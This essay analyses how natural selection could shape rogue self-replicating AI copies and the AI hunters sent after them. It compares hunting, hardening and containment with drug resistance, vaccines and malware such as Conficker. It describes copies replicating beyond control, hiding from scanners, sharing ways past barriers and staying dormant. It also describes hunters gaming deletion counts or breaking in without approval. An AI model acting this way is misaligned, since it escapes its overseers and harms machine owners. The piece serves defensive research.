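In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals in a population differ, the differences affect their survival and reproduction, and offspring tend to inherit the differences. None of these requires genes or cells, so software can meet them. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems will meet them, and that the danger is therefore "a question of degree". *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) adds that variation must not be too large, because improvements can't build up if the changes in each generation destroy the previous generation's improvements.

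Rogue copies would certainly leave unequal numbers of descendants, but much of the difference would be due to luck. A copy that survives because it landed on an unwatched television box has no useful trait to pass on. Selection occurs only if some of the difference comes from the copies themselves, such as how they name files or choose targets.

Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a model that copies its own weight file makes exact copies, so there is no variation for selection to act on. He then added mutations, building replicators from networks with at most about 1.2 million parameters. Their weights encoded both a controller for a simple task and the program that copied and altered the weights. Over as many as 5,000 generations, the survivors' accuracy at the task rose from 50% to between 57% and 60% on average, then stopped improving.

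At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because mutations broke the copying program faster than selection removed them. Twelve populations survived at that rate because they stopped mutating. In nearly every working member, a two-character change had turned most of the instruction that altered the weights into a comment, which the computer ignores. These members copied themselves exactly, and they took over because none of their offspring were broken. When Hintze gave exact copies no credit, all 80 further populations died out.

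His results make it unlikely that a large model would evolve through random changes to its weights, but a rogue AI could vary in other ways. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking an AI system for five properties:

- it can start new instances by itself;
- its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one instance to the next;
- it has some way of rewriting them;
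- some pressure, such as a benchmark or the need to avoid removal, determines which versions last;
- it can reach outside resources such as cloud servers.

A rogue population could have all five. If a copy works out how a scanner recognised its predecessor and leaves a note explaining this to its successors, they inherit a difference without any change to the weights. Rogue systems built on different models would also differ from the start, and selection can act on these existing variants without new mutations. Hintze thinks the remaining route for large models is to copy the weights and then train the copy further on material that it inherits and changes. He did not test this idea, which he calls "Lamarckian self-modification" after the biologist Lamarck, who thought that parents pass on traits they acquire in life.

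The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, add that a process can meet Lewontin's conditions and still be only marginally Darwinian. Most computer viruses, for example, reproduce at different rates but don't mutate. Natural selection also explains less when lineages freely borrow improvements from one another. Such borrowing is still a problem for defenders, because a trick that can be copied from unrelated systems spreads faster than it would through descent alone.

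### Does imperfect control breed escape?

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about "evolvable AI" in the journal PNAS. Their abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people control which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which reproduction depends on success in an open environment. According to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, their central claim about defence is that imperfect control of reproduction selects most strongly for traits that allow systems to escape that control. They model this on how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. They conclude that people must keep complete, centralised control over AI reproduction.

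The claim covers containment and hardening as well as hunting. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes a passage about an "imperfect containment measure". A patch, a cloud company's identity check and a hunt all control reproduction imperfectly. If the claim is right, defenders who replace hunting with hardening change which traits selection favours but don't avoid selection.

Boudry's main reply is that today's AI is domesticated. Developers choose which models to keep, much as breeders choose dogs, and they and their customers want obedient ones. If a model deceives people, its developer retrains it. Müller and his co-authors see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. In this system, coding agents rewrite their own code and the better ones leave descendants. Boudry answers that people wrote the coding tests that determine which agents count as better.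 He contrasts the machine with Tierra, an enclosed digital world where programs competed for memory and processing time, and where parasites evolved without anyone selecting them.

The PNAS paper had anticipated the comparison with breeding. Farmers bred animals for traits such as milk, which don't affect whether people can control the animal, while developers select AI for intelligence, which may help it escape control. Boudry points to chess programs, which now far outplay every grandmaster but are no harder to control. The example is weak because a chess program can only play chess, whereas developers train agents to operate computers. Some of those agents broke into other companies in 2026.

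*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, July 2026) adds that developers can judge a complex system only by how it behaves in tests, which may miss rare catastrophic failures. It cites the Palisade experiment as evidence that a move to uncontrolled evolution is now possible, but accepts that evolution did not produce the ability shown there. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that breeders also judged animals by appearance for millennia without knowing any genetics. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

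Most of this dispute is about how likely a rogue population is to arise. Such a population is by definition outside human control, which puts it in the ecosystem scenario, where the two sides agree. Boudry accepts that any attempt to eradicate feral AI would select for evading control. But he expects a long arms race with no permanent winner, like the one between malware and the people who defend against it, while Szathmáry fears that evolvable AI could replace or dominate humans.

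Domestication might still give defenders more time. Boudry thinks a drive for dominance or self-preservation would have to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. A thousand generations would take about 14 years at one successor every five days, as in the illustrative case, but only 39 days at the laboratory rate of one every 56 minutes. However, a copy can evade a particular scanner without any such drive, as long as it differs from the copies the scanner recognises.

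The claim that selection acts "most strongly" on escape does not hold in general, because the strength of that selection depends on how much the defence slows the copies' growth. If a weak defence reduces growth by 0.02 a day, a variant that escapes 80% of it gains 0.016, while a variant that tries 10% more hosts gains 0.02.

### Equal suppression rewards escape equally

In the spread model's illustrative case, either defence could cut growth from 0.1 a day to −0.06. Hunters could do this by raising the daily removal rate from 0.1 to 0.26, which shortens a copy's average life from ten days to just under four. Owners could do it by hardening their machines until only 2% of attempts succeed instead of 10%.

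Now add a variant that escapes 80% of whichever defence it meets. It regains 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.128 a day and so grows at 0.068. More generally, if a defence cuts growth by s and a variant escapes a fraction e of it, the variant's advantage over ordinary copies is

advantage = e × s.

The formula is the same for a hunt and for a patch. To a first approximation, then, equal suppression rewards escape equally.

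| Per copy, per day | New copies | Removals | Growth | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.20 | 0.10 | +0.10 | 2.0 |
| Hunt, ordinary copy | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 | 0.77 |
| Hunt, escape variant | 0.20 | 0.132 | +0.068 | 1.5 |
| Hardening, ordinary copy | 0.04 | 0.10 | −0.06 | 0.4 |
| Hardening, escape variant | 0.168 | 0.10 | +0.068 | 1.7 |

The change could be hard to see from outside. Suppose the defence starts when there are 8,000 copies, eight of them escape variants. The total falls for about 53 days, to roughly 630 copies, and defenders would think they were winning. By then almost half of the remaining copies are variants. The population starts growing again and passes 8,000 after about 102 days. The defence that worked the first time now barely slows it. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) therefore advises evaluators to check which lineages remain after a safeguard acts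 and how many new copies can still appear.

The more strongly a defence suppresses rogue systems, the more a system also gains by escaping it. *Aggressive Chemotherapy and the Selection of Drug Resistant Pathogens* reports that, in mice, heavier drug treatment left larger populations of resistant parasites. Any strong defence has this drawback, but that is a poor reason to choose a weak one if the rogue population would otherwise double every week.

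Hunting and hardening are only approximately equal, because they act at different points in a copy's life. Hunted copies keep reproducing at the full rate until hunters reach them, while hardening prevents most of the copying. As 8,000 ordinary copies die out, they make about 27,000 new copies under the hunt but only about 5,300 under hardening. If one copying in 1,000 produces an escape variant by chance, about 27 variants arise under the hunt and about five under hardening. Many of those would die out through bad luck while still rare, leaving about nine lasting lines of variants under the hunt and about two under hardening. Hardening therefore has a modest advantage, at least while variants arise by chance.

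### Which trait, how many copies, how many barriers

Hunting favours copies that conceal themselves by using little computing power, resembling ordinary software or staying dormant. Hardening favours copies that are skilled at breaking in, and containment favours copies that can move through permitted routes, for example by using a stolen customer account.

It isn't obvious whether it is worse for rogue systems to become good at hiding, which hunting encourages, or good at breaking in, which hardening encourages. Systems that hide well are harder to count and harder for owners to evict, so hunting can undermine eviction, which hardened organisations also need. Systems that are good at breaking in can reach places that used to be safe, such as a hospital or a water company. However, hardening doesn't create the incentive to break in, because a copy that enters more machines leaves more descendants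 whether or not anyone has hardened them. Hunting does create the incentive to hide from hunters, although copies already gain something by hiding from owners who might evict them.

Concealment can also slow a copy's spread. In the case above, a variant that escapes 80% of the hunt grows only if it keeps making more than 0.132 new copies a day. If it stays quiet by trying half as many hosts, it makes 0.1 a day and dies out with the rest. Hunting might therefore push a population towards slower spread, which would give owners more time to patch, unless copies learn to hide without slowing down.

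The number of copies when the defence starts matters more than the type of defence. If owners have hardened their machines before the first copy gets loose, that copy leaves fewer than one descendant on average, and the chance of an escape variant among them is about one in 1,500. If hunters start at 8,000 copies, the population has already been through about 16,000 copying events and produced around 16 variants, and those that arose early have multiplied along with the other copies. Hardening has the advantage here because people can do it in advance, while hunting can't start until there are rogue copies to find. If owners patch their machines only after 8,000 copies exist, the same variants will already be present.

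A steady supply of new rogue copies weakens this advantage. Cadotte shows that copies can accumulate even when each leaves fewer than one successor on average, if an outside source keeps producing them. Suppose ten new copies a day escape from badly run laboratories into a population that otherwise shrinks by 6% a day. The population settles at about 167 copies, which would produce an escape variant about every 150 days under hardening and about every 30 days under the hunt. If the number of copies escaping each day keeps growing, so does the population. Stopping escapes at the source therefore reduces both the number of copies and the chances for variants to appear.

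Defenders can also make variants rarer by requiring a copy to pass several barriers. If a copying has a one in 1,000 chance of producing a variant that passes any particular barrier, and the chances are independent, then after N copyings the expected number of variants that pass all k barriers is

N × (1/1,000)ᵏ.

After 100,000 copies, this comes to 100 variants for one barrier, 0.1 for two, and 0.0001 for three. Engineers who design bacteria for release outdoors face the same problem. *Decision pathways for genetically modified phosphate-solubilizing bacteria* warns that a field holds so many bacteria that some will almost certainly escape a kill switch that depends on a single gene.

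Hunters could use the same arithmetic by combining detectors that monitor different things, such as network traffic, power use and visits to decoys. But all the barriers have to be in place at once. If owners add them one at a time, the 100 variants that pass the first barrier can multiply until some of their descendants pass the second. Uneven hardening has a similar effect, because a population can grow on machines with one barrier while it accumulates the changes it needs to pass three.

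Switching between defences can even make a rogue population grow. Cadotte gives an example with two sets of rules, either of which would eliminate the population if kept in force. In a simple version, copies run on servers or household devices. Under the first rule, each server copy leaves two copies on household devices, and each household copy leaves none. The second rule is the reverse. Either rule alone ends the population within two generations, but if the rules alternate every generation, the population doubles each time. Real defences would rarely line up so badly, but defenders can't assume that alternating between hunting and hardening is safe just because each works alone.

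### Copies that search and share

The calculation with three barriers assumes that variants arise by blind chance and that passing one barrier doesn't help with the next. Neither assumption fits an AI agent well. An agent that steals an administrator's password may pass three barriers at once. If a copy that can pass the first barrier has a one in ten chance at each of the others, about one in 100,000 copies will pass all three, which is 10,000 times as many as if the barriers were independent.

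Sharing weakens the defence further. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains that bacteria can acquire resistance by copying genes from quite different lineages, and that AI could similarly find and adopt code that others have written. If copies pool what they learn, a different copy can solve each of the three barriers. At the same one in 1,000 chance, the population has a 98% probability of solving all three within 5,000 copyings. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages and files in July 2026, so such sharing is plausible.

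Containment can also keep copies of a rogue system from learning from each other, an effect the spread model leaves out. If defenders cut the channels copies use to share what they learn, each lineage has to find its own way past each barrier, which makes the barriers more nearly independent. Sharing doesn't help copies against a mechanical interlock, because there is no way past it to discover.

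Deliberate search can also speed up adaptation. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) compare three kinds of adaptation mathematically. In their model, members of a lineage choose between two actions, and only the action that suits current conditions leaves offspring. They ask how quickly the lineage recovers after each action's odds of success change. Under Darwinian evolution, behaviour stays fixed from parent to child, so the lineage recovers only as members that already behave well become common, which can take arbitrarily long if they are rare at first. Under Lamarckian evolution, members learn during their lives and pass on what they learned. Under what the paper calls agent-directed evolution, members also generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. If learning is effective enough, Lamarckian evolution is faster than Darwinian, and agent-directed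 evolution is the fastest.

Testing more variants always speeds up adaptation in their model, but with diminishing returns. In the most favourable case, the gain grows with the logarithm of the number of variants, so testing 100 brings about twice the gain of testing ten. On hard problems, the gain levels off. The model is abstract, and its members never face an opponent. Still, it suggests that a rogue population of learning agents could adapt much faster than the several weeks selection took in the calculation above, and that difficult barriers limit how much extra searching helps.

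Under the same model, irregular hunting might favour a mixed population of active and dormant copies. A lineage grows fastest in the long run when the share of members choosing each action matches the probability that the action succeeds. If sweeps catch every active copy in one generation out of ten, the most successful lineage keeps a tenth of its copies dormant. In the model, copies that choose wrongly leave no offspring. This overstates the penalty for dormancy, since dormant copies would simply wait.

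Hardening also gives copies more chances to learn, which reverses part of its advantage. On the first day against 8,000 copies, hardening blocks 1,280 break-ins that would otherwise have succeeded, and the hunt removes 1,280 extra copies. A blocked copy is still running and can investigate why it failed, whereas a deleted copy learns nothing, and its relatives learn only if they were watching or it had left a record. If one blocked break-in in 100 teaches a copy how to get past the defence, hardening produces about 13 escape variants on the first day, 40 times as many as chance mutation would.

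Owners can limit this by giving intruders less to learn from. A login page can reject an attempt without showing which check failed, and a network can cut off a machine after a few suspicious tries. A copy has fewer chances to experiment if failed tries often lead to eviction, but a patient one can keep trying indefinitely on a hardened system that no one monitors.

### Why resilience selects little and still isn't enough

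Resilience puts little pressure on copies to escape. Overriding a boiler's safety valve does not give a copy more descendants, so selection does not favour copies that can do it, and s in the formula above is zero. Copies that spread faster still become more common, as they would with no defence.

But if s is zero, the population also keeps growing at 0.1 a day. In another month, 8,000 copies become about 160,000. By then, systems have been copied about 320,000 times, enough to produce about 320 variants that can pass any particular barrier. Defenders who relied on resilience alone before starting to hunt would face more copies and more variants than if they had started earlier. Restoring machines from backups is an exception, because it favours copies that can get into the backups.

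An intermediate strategy would hold the population steady instead of trying to eliminate it. *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent* describes a belief in agriculture that pesticides stay effective longer when they are used to contain pests rather than eradicate them. In the spread model, a defence that brings growth to zero gives the 80% escape variant an advantage of 0.08 a day instead of 0.128. However, the strategy works best if ordinary pests compete with resistant ones and keep them rare. Rogue copies would compete like this only if suitable machines were scarce, and a steady population would keep producing variants. The strategy therefore seems much less promising against rogue AI than against insects.

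### Selection on the hunters

Boudry expects that defenders will need "docile and fully domesticated AIs" to hunt the feral ones. Those hunters would face selection too if defenders copied the most successful versions and altered them to keep up with the rogue systems. If defenders measure success by counting deletions, a hunter can score well by deleting harmless programs that look suspicious or by concentrating on easy targets. It would even benefit from leaving a few rogue copies running, since they would produce more copies to delete later.

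In Lo and Zhao's model, agents with a wrong measure of success keep improving by that measure, and testing more variants only takes them to the wrong behaviour sooner. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the error, but perhaps slowly. For hunters, the correction might come only after they had damaged many people's machines.

Selection can also break a safety guarantee without any individual hunter changing. Cadotte proves that a population can exceed a certified limit on unauthorised reproduction because its riskier members become more common. The same can happen with unauthorised break-ins. Suppose a careful version of a hunter enters a machine without approval in one job out of 1,000, and a reckless version in one out of 20. The reckless version finds more rogue copies, so defenders make 10% more copies of it than of the careful one in each round. If it starts as 1% of the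 hunters, the average rate of unauthorised entry is about 0.15%. After 33 rounds the rate passes 1%, although neither version's behaviour has changed since it was tested.

These changes complete an arms race in which each side affects which members of the other survive. Hunters remove the copies they can recognise, which leaves the better-hidden ones, and defenders then copy the hunters that can find those. The PNAS paper's abstract warns of a "harmful coevolutionary arms race", and AI hunters that change in response to rogue copies would be one side of it. The two sides could also acquire each other's tools. A rogue copy that captured a hunter's program could gain its methods of breaking in, so sending hunters with those tools onto other people's machines risks arming the rogue systems.

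Hardening also involves an arms race, since attackers adapt to patches and defenders write new ones. Selection could favour patch-writing AI systems that do the wrong thing, such as making a warning disappear without fixing the flaw. But a bad patch usually affects only the software it goes into, and the software's owner can remove it, whereas a badly selected hunter already has the skills and permission to enter other people's machines.

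Boudry's domestication argument applies to hunters only while people decide which of them to copy. A rogue population that adapts in days would pressure defenders to let hunters update themselves, or to copy whichever version had recently been most successful. In either case, survival in the field would start to replace human choice in determining which hunters are copied.

Hintze found that exact copying stops evolution, so defenders could use it for their hunters. They could check that every hunter is identical to an approved version, keep learned notes from passing between hunters, and make all changes centrally. For AI agents in general, Rana and Singh propose signed versions that developers can revoke, with records of descent. Independent testers could judge each new version by how much it harms bystanders as well as by how many rogue copies it removes. Hunters would then improve only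 as fast as people could test them, while the rogue copies would have no such limit.

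## What medicine and malware show about defences and adaptation

The spread model suggests that hunting and hardening reward escape equally if they suppress copies equally. If so, the two should differ mainly in how early they act and how many barriers they put in a copy's way. Doctors and security teams have fought adapting diseases and malware for decades, so their experience offers a test of that idea. Viruses, bacteria and other pathogens change at random and can't plan, while malware changes when its human authors rewrite it. A rogue AI might rewrite itself, which would make it more like malware and its author combined.

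### Why drugs fail sooner than vaccines

Six years after penicillin was introduced, most samples of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* from British hospitals were resistant to it. The smallpox vaccine kept working until the disease was eradicated, because no strain emerged that could spread among vaccinated people. Kennedy and Read (2017), in *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?*, ask why this contrast is so common. Drugs and vaccines both suppress pathogens strongly, so both should strongly favour resistant variants. The difference between bacteria and viruses can't explain the contrast either, since viruses resistant to new influenza and herpes drugs appeared within a few years of the drugs' approval.

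Their explanation is that vaccines usually act earlier than drugs and attack more targets at once. An infection typically starts with a few viruses or bacteria and grows enormously before the patient feels ill. A doctor who waits for symptoms treats a large population that already contains variants and can spread to other people. A vaccinated person's immune system attacks while the population is still small. In rodents, vaccination cut the peak number of tuberculosis bacteria by a factor of 100 to 100,000.

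Early action also removes the advantage of partial resistance. For example, a variant that survives treatment two days longer than its relatives gets two more days to infect others if treatment starts when the patient is already infectious. But if treatment starts early enough, the variant dies before it can infect anyone, so surviving longer doesn't help it spread.

Resistance routinely evolves when doctors give the HIV drug zidovudine alone to patients who already have HIV, but the same drug cut the risk of infection fivefold when healthcare workers took it just after exposure to the virus. This suggests that much of a vaccine's advantage over drugs comes from acting early rather than from the other differences between them. It also supports the earlier point that hardening is most useful when owners do it in advance, though a hunt that caught the first few rogue copies within hours would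 have the same advantage.

But early treatment can also help resistance spread if resistant variants already exist, so Kennedy and Read advise checking for them before giving preventive drugs widely. For rogue AI, the equivalent of resistant variants probably already exists. Models learn from public text, which describes most standard defences, and their developers test them on hacking exercises. A rogue copy could therefore know how to get past a common defence before encountering it.

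The number of targets affects how long a defence lasts. A typical drug interferes with one step in a pathogen's chemistry, while a vaccine prompts the body to make many kinds of antibody. After a tetanus booster, a healthy person has about 100 different antibodies against the tetanus toxin. Measles and polio viruses often escape a single kind of antibody in the laboratory, but the vaccines against both have remained effective for decades. Doctors get a similar effect by giving HIV and tuberculosis patients several drugs at once. These examples support putting several barriers on each machine. Kennedy and Read calculate that early action and multiple targets together delay resistance much more than either does alone.

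Antibodies also differ between people, so a variant that gets past one immune system may fail against another. Kennedy and Read compare this to a treatment mosaic, in which doctors give different patients different drugs. A mosaic of defences should slow escape in the spread model too. Suppose owners replace one defence with four equally strong ones, each on a quarter of machines. In the illustrative case, a variant that escapes 80% of one defence now gains 0.032 a day over ordinary copies, instead of 0.128. Ordinary copies shrink at 0.06 a day, so the variant still shrinks, at 0.028.

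That result assumes copies meet machines at random, as viruses meet people. An AI agent can look for machines it knows how to enter. If the variant tries only the quarter of machines it can enter, it grows at 0.068 a day, as if the other three defences did not exist, until it runs short of targets. Mosaics would therefore protect better if outsiders could not tell which defence a machine had. Most computers are also far more alike than people are. Millions of them run the same program with the same patch, so a method that works on one often works on the rest.

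Kennedy and Read check their theory against the few vaccines that pathogens have escaped. The hepatitis B vaccine relies almost entirely on one site made of nine amino acids, and any one of several mutations lets the virus escape. A bacterium that infects farmed salmon and trout escaped its vaccine in four separate lineages, each time through a single mutation affecting the machinery that builds its tail. One type of pneumonia bacterium covered by a vaccine escaped by picking up genes from a type the vaccine didn't cover, which resembles a rogue copy adopting another system's code.

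The history of whooping cough vaccines suggests that simplifying a working defence can weaken it. The original vaccine contained whole bacteria, and many countries replaced it with one containing only a few of their proteins. Strains that lacked pertactin, one of those proteins, then became more common in several countries, and more so among vaccinated patients than unvaccinated ones. The newer vaccine may also let people catch and spread the infection without falling ill, so it may lack both of the advantages that Kennedy and Read describe.

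These cases fit the theory well, but they are few, and researchers may have made vaccines mainly against pathogens that change little. HIV and malaria change quickly, which is one reason vaccines against them have been so hard to make. Kennedy and Read acknowledge this possible bias, though they think their theory would explain it. They also note that vaccines kept providing large benefits after the first resistant strains appeared, so an escape variant doesn't by itself mean a defence has failed.

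Hardening would probably be less durable against rogue AI than medicine suggests. An AI agent can study a network and plan a way around its defences, which a virus can't do with the immune system. The advice to act early and use several barriers still applies, but the protection may not last for decades as it can in medicine.

### Blocking an infection or softening its effects

Some vaccines keep a pathogen out, and others let it in but keep the host alive. This is roughly the difference between barriers and resilience. Gandon, Mackinnon and colleagues argue in *Imperfect vaccination* that vaccines that make infection less likely select against virulence (how deadly a pathogen is to its host). They argue that vaccines that only slow the pathogen's growth inside the host select for higher virulence and may make the pathogen impossible to eradicate.

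Their argument, which builds on a model from 2001, starts from a trade-off. A virus that multiplies faster inside its host spreads more each day but may kill the host sooner. In the simplest version, the number of new infections from one infected host is

R = β / (ν + α),

where β is the number of hosts it infects per day, ν is the daily rate of recovery and α is the daily rate of death from the infection. Suppose a mild strain has β = 0.3 and α = 0.05, a deadly strain has β = 0.5 and α = 0.45, and ν is 0.05 for both. R is 3 for the mild strain and 1 for the deadly one, so the mild strain wins. If a vaccine prevents all the deaths but none of the spread, R rises to 6 for the mild strain and 10 for the deadly one. The deadly strain now wins, and unvaccinated hosts who catch it die. A vaccine that blocked 90% of infections would instead bring R down to 0.3 and 0.1, and both strains would die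 out.

Marek's disease, which affects chickens, provides the best experimental evidence. The virus spreads through dust from infected birds' feathers, and the vaccines that farmers have used since 1970 prevent illness but not infection. *Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens* (Read, Baigent and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which researchers divided 200 chicks into ten groups of 20. They vaccinated half the groups at one day old and infected all the chicks eight days later, using a different strain for each pair of groups.

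The mildest strain killed 60% of unvaccinated birds over two months. The two deadliest killed every unvaccinated bird within ten days, before the birds had shed much virus. Only a few vaccinated birds died, all late in the experiment and all from the most virulent strains. Vaccinated birds shed less virus on any given day, but they lived so much longer that their total output of the deadliest strains rose by several orders of magnitude, exceeding even the output of the mildest strain.

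A second experiment tested whether the extra virus spread to other birds by housing ten infected birds with ten healthy, unvaccinated ones. Unvaccinated birds infected with either of the two deadliest strains died within ten days, and none of their companions caught the virus. Vaccinated birds infected with the same strains lived for at least 30 days, and all of their companions caught the virus and died. A third, slightly less deadly strain also spread from unvaccinated birds, but vaccinating the infected birds made it reach their companions about nine days sooner. Later trials with a commercial breed showed that vaccinated birds could pass the deadliest strain to one another.

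The experiments show that such vaccines can keep very deadly strains in circulation but, as Read and colleagues stress, not that vaccination made the virus deadlier in the first place. The virus certainly changed. Until the 1950s it mostly caused mild paralysis, and *The evolution of virulence in human pathogens* cites virus recovered from ancient chicken skeletons as further evidence that it became more virulent. But poultry farming changed over the same period. For example, meat chickens now live half as long as they once did, which favours a virus that spreads quickly.

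*Livestock disease resilience* describes a later experiment that points the opposite way. Unvaccinated birds were less likely to fall ill if they caught the virus from vaccinated birds than from unvaccinated ones. The vaccinated birds shed less virus, so they probably passed on a smaller dose. Vaccination has also greatly reduced farmers' losses despite the deadlier strains, so the experiments are a reason to supplement vaccination with measures that block spread, such as better hygiene, rather than to abandon it.

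Bull and Antia (2022), in *Which ‘imperfect vaccines’ encourage the evolution of higher virulence?*, doubt that many vaccines would select for higher virulence. The argument that they would assumes that the host's death limits spread, but many viruses are limited by something milder, such as a sick host staying at home. A virus could respond to a vaccine that slows its growth by growing faster, which would make it more dangerous to the unvaccinated. Gandon's model assumed this response, but the virus could instead change so that vaccinated people's immune systems no longer recognised it, which might not make it more dangerous. Bull and Antia point out that no human vaccine is known to have caused a large rise in virulence in almost a century of use.

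Damage to a machine may shorten the life of a rogue AI copy running on it, because owners are more likely to investigate a slow or faulty machine. Suppose a quiet copy tries to break into two hosts a day and lasts ten days, as in the illustrative case, while a greedy copy tries four a day but slows its machine so much that the owner wipes it after two and a half days. R is 2 for the quiet copy and 1 for the greedy one. If owners then buy enough spare capacity that nobody notices the slowdown, both copies last ten days. The greedy copy's R rises to 4, and owners without spare capacity face twice as many break-in attempts from each greedy copy as from each quiet one.

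So resilience can do harm if it lets infected machines keep running. It still creates little pressure to escape, as found earlier, but it can remove a pressure that had kept aggressive copies rare. Restoring a machine from a clean backup avoids this problem because it ends the infection.

Some measures that limit damage may even select against harmful behaviour. Diphtheria vaccines neutralise the toxin that the bacteria make. *The adaptive evolution of virulence* explains that the bacteria still use resources to make the toxin, so a highly effective vaccine of this kind can favour less virulent strains. Backups could have a similar effect on rogue AI copies that lock files and demand ransoms to pay for servers. If victims can restore their files and refuse to pay, those copies gain nothing from the effort, and copies that don't demand ransoms spread faster.

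### Why owners may settle for tolerance

In biology, resistance is a host's ability to limit infection, and tolerance is its ability to live with infection. *Evolutionary dynamics of pathogen resistance and tolerance* (Roy and Kirchner, 2000) shows that the two spread differently even if they help an individual host equally at first. As a resistance gene spreads, the disease becomes rarer, so the gene gives less benefit. A gene for complete resistance therefore never spreads to the whole population, and natural selection for resistance alone can't eliminate the disease. As a tolerance gene spreads, the disease becomes more common and the gene gives more benefit, so it tends to spread to everyone. In field studies of plants infected with rust fungi, resistance varied among plants of the same species while tolerance tended to be universal, as predicted.

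Computer owners choose their defences instead of inheriting them, but they face similar incentives. Suppose hardening a machine takes ten hours of work a year and recovering from a break-in takes 100. Hardening is then worthwhile only if the yearly risk of a break-in is above 10%. If the risk starts at 40%, many owners will harden, but each hardened machine leaves fewer rogue copies to attack the others. Once the risk falls to 10%, the remaining owners have no reason to harden, and the rogue population survives on their machines.

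Suppose owners instead spend ten hours a year on spare equipment that cuts the time lost to a break-in to 20 hours but leaves the copy running. This is worthwhile if the yearly risk of a break-in is above 12.5%. Because the equipment doesn't stop copies from spreading, the risk keeps rising and more owners have reason to buy it. Owners acting separately could all become well protected against the effects of rogue AI while the number of copies grew. Hardening enough machines to reduce that number would probably take something stronger than each owner's self-interest, such as automatic updates or legal requirements.

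*Maintenance of host variation in tolerance to pathogens and parasites* (2008) distinguishes tolerance that keeps an infected host alive, which benefits the parasite, from tolerance that only keeps the host fertile, which does not. By the same reasoning, equipment that keeps an infected server running helps a rogue copy of an AI, but a boiler's safety valve does not.

### How Conficker's authors answered domain blocking

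Malware shows how an opponent that can plan responds to defences. Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, infected millions of Windows computers through a flaw for which Microsoft had released a patch weeks earlier. Infected computers then had to find a server for new code or instructions. Defenders could have blocked a server whose address was listed in the worm, so the worm used a formula to generate a new list of website names each day. Its creators could run the same formula and only had to register one name on the list to regain control.

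Communications of the ACM describes such formulas as a "retort" to defenders' growing skill at cutting infected computers off from the servers that controlled them. Defenders then worked out Conficker's formula and began registering the names first. According to CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and Industry Response* (2009), they were soon spending thousands of dollars a day to register 500 names a day for the first two versions. In early February 2009, the companies that run the internet's name registries agreed to block the names themselves. On 12 February, Microsoft announced the joint effort and offered a $250,000 reward for information leading to the arrest of Conficker's creators. Eight days later, Microsoft received reports of a new version.

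| | Conficker A | Conficker B | Conficker C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeared | November 2008 | December 2008 | February 2009 |
| Names generated per day | 250 | 250 | 50,000 from 1 April 2009 |
| Endings such as .com or .org | 5 | 8 | 110 |
| Direct sharing between infected computers | No | No | Yes |

The new version took the malware's authors very little work but made the defenders' job 200 times larger. If defenders missed one name in 1,000, they would miss one every four days under the old formula and 50 every day under the new one. They also had to persuade registries in more than 100 countries to help, and some national registries refused to block names without a court order. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), written for ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, concludes that blocking names "does not scale". Infected computers could also now pass updates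 directly to one another, so the malware's authors depended less on names.

Yet the blocking seems to have slowed the spread of the new version. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that nearly a million computers received that version despite the blocking, while millions stayed on the old ones. This supports using containment to stop rogue copies from sharing what they learn. The defenders considered keeping control of the network from its authors their greatest success, and failing to clean up the infected computers their greatest failure. The study relied on interviews with 15 of those defenders, though, and nobody knew what the worm's authors had meant to do with the network, so they might have left it idle even without the blocking.

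The patch was a simpler defence and lasted better. It closed the flaw on every machine where it was installed, and the worm's creators never found a way to reopen it. But a security company estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009, and millions with pirated copies of Windows could not get it. Conficker B also reached some machines without using the flaw, because it added other ways to spread, including USB sticks. It is unclear whether its creators added these because owners were patching.

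The Conficker worm was also built to resist removal. It turned off Windows updates and security warnings, and later versions blocked antivirus programs from updating. It also reset the restore points that let owners return a computer to an earlier state, so owners need backups that an intruder on the machine can't reach. The worm accepted new code only if it carried its creators' digital signature, so police could not have sent it the kind of self-delete command they later sent to PlugX.

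The comparison with rogue AI is imperfect because Conficker depended on its developers for every improvement, and they needed a channel to deliver it. A rogue AI copy that had its own weights would keep working even if defenders blocked its connections. Conficker's developers took weeks to respond to the blocking. A rogue AI that could write its own updates might respond faster, but it might also make mistakes, as Conficker's developers did when they wrote the starting date of 1 April into the code, where defenders could find it.

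### Takedowns and blocked macros

Emotet and TrickBot were networks of infected computers that criminals used to steal information and deliver other malware. In October 2020 Microsoft obtained a US court order and worked with other companies to cut off many of TrickBot's control servers. TrickBot's operators set up new servers and carried on for more than a year. In January 2021 police from several countries seized Emotet's servers, and in April they used Emotet's own update system to remove it from infected computers. Emotet returned in November, when computers infected with TrickBot began installing a new version of it.

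Pursuit therefore stopped Emotet for about ten months, sparing the people it would have attacked in that time, but only disrupted TrickBot. The case also shows that one surviving network can restart another that defenders have removed. The people behind the malware could rebuild it after losing the computers because they still had the code and the skill. A rogue AI population would have no such people behind it, so removing every copy might end it. But each copy would contain what was needed to restart the population, whereas Emotet's infected computers were of little use without their operators.

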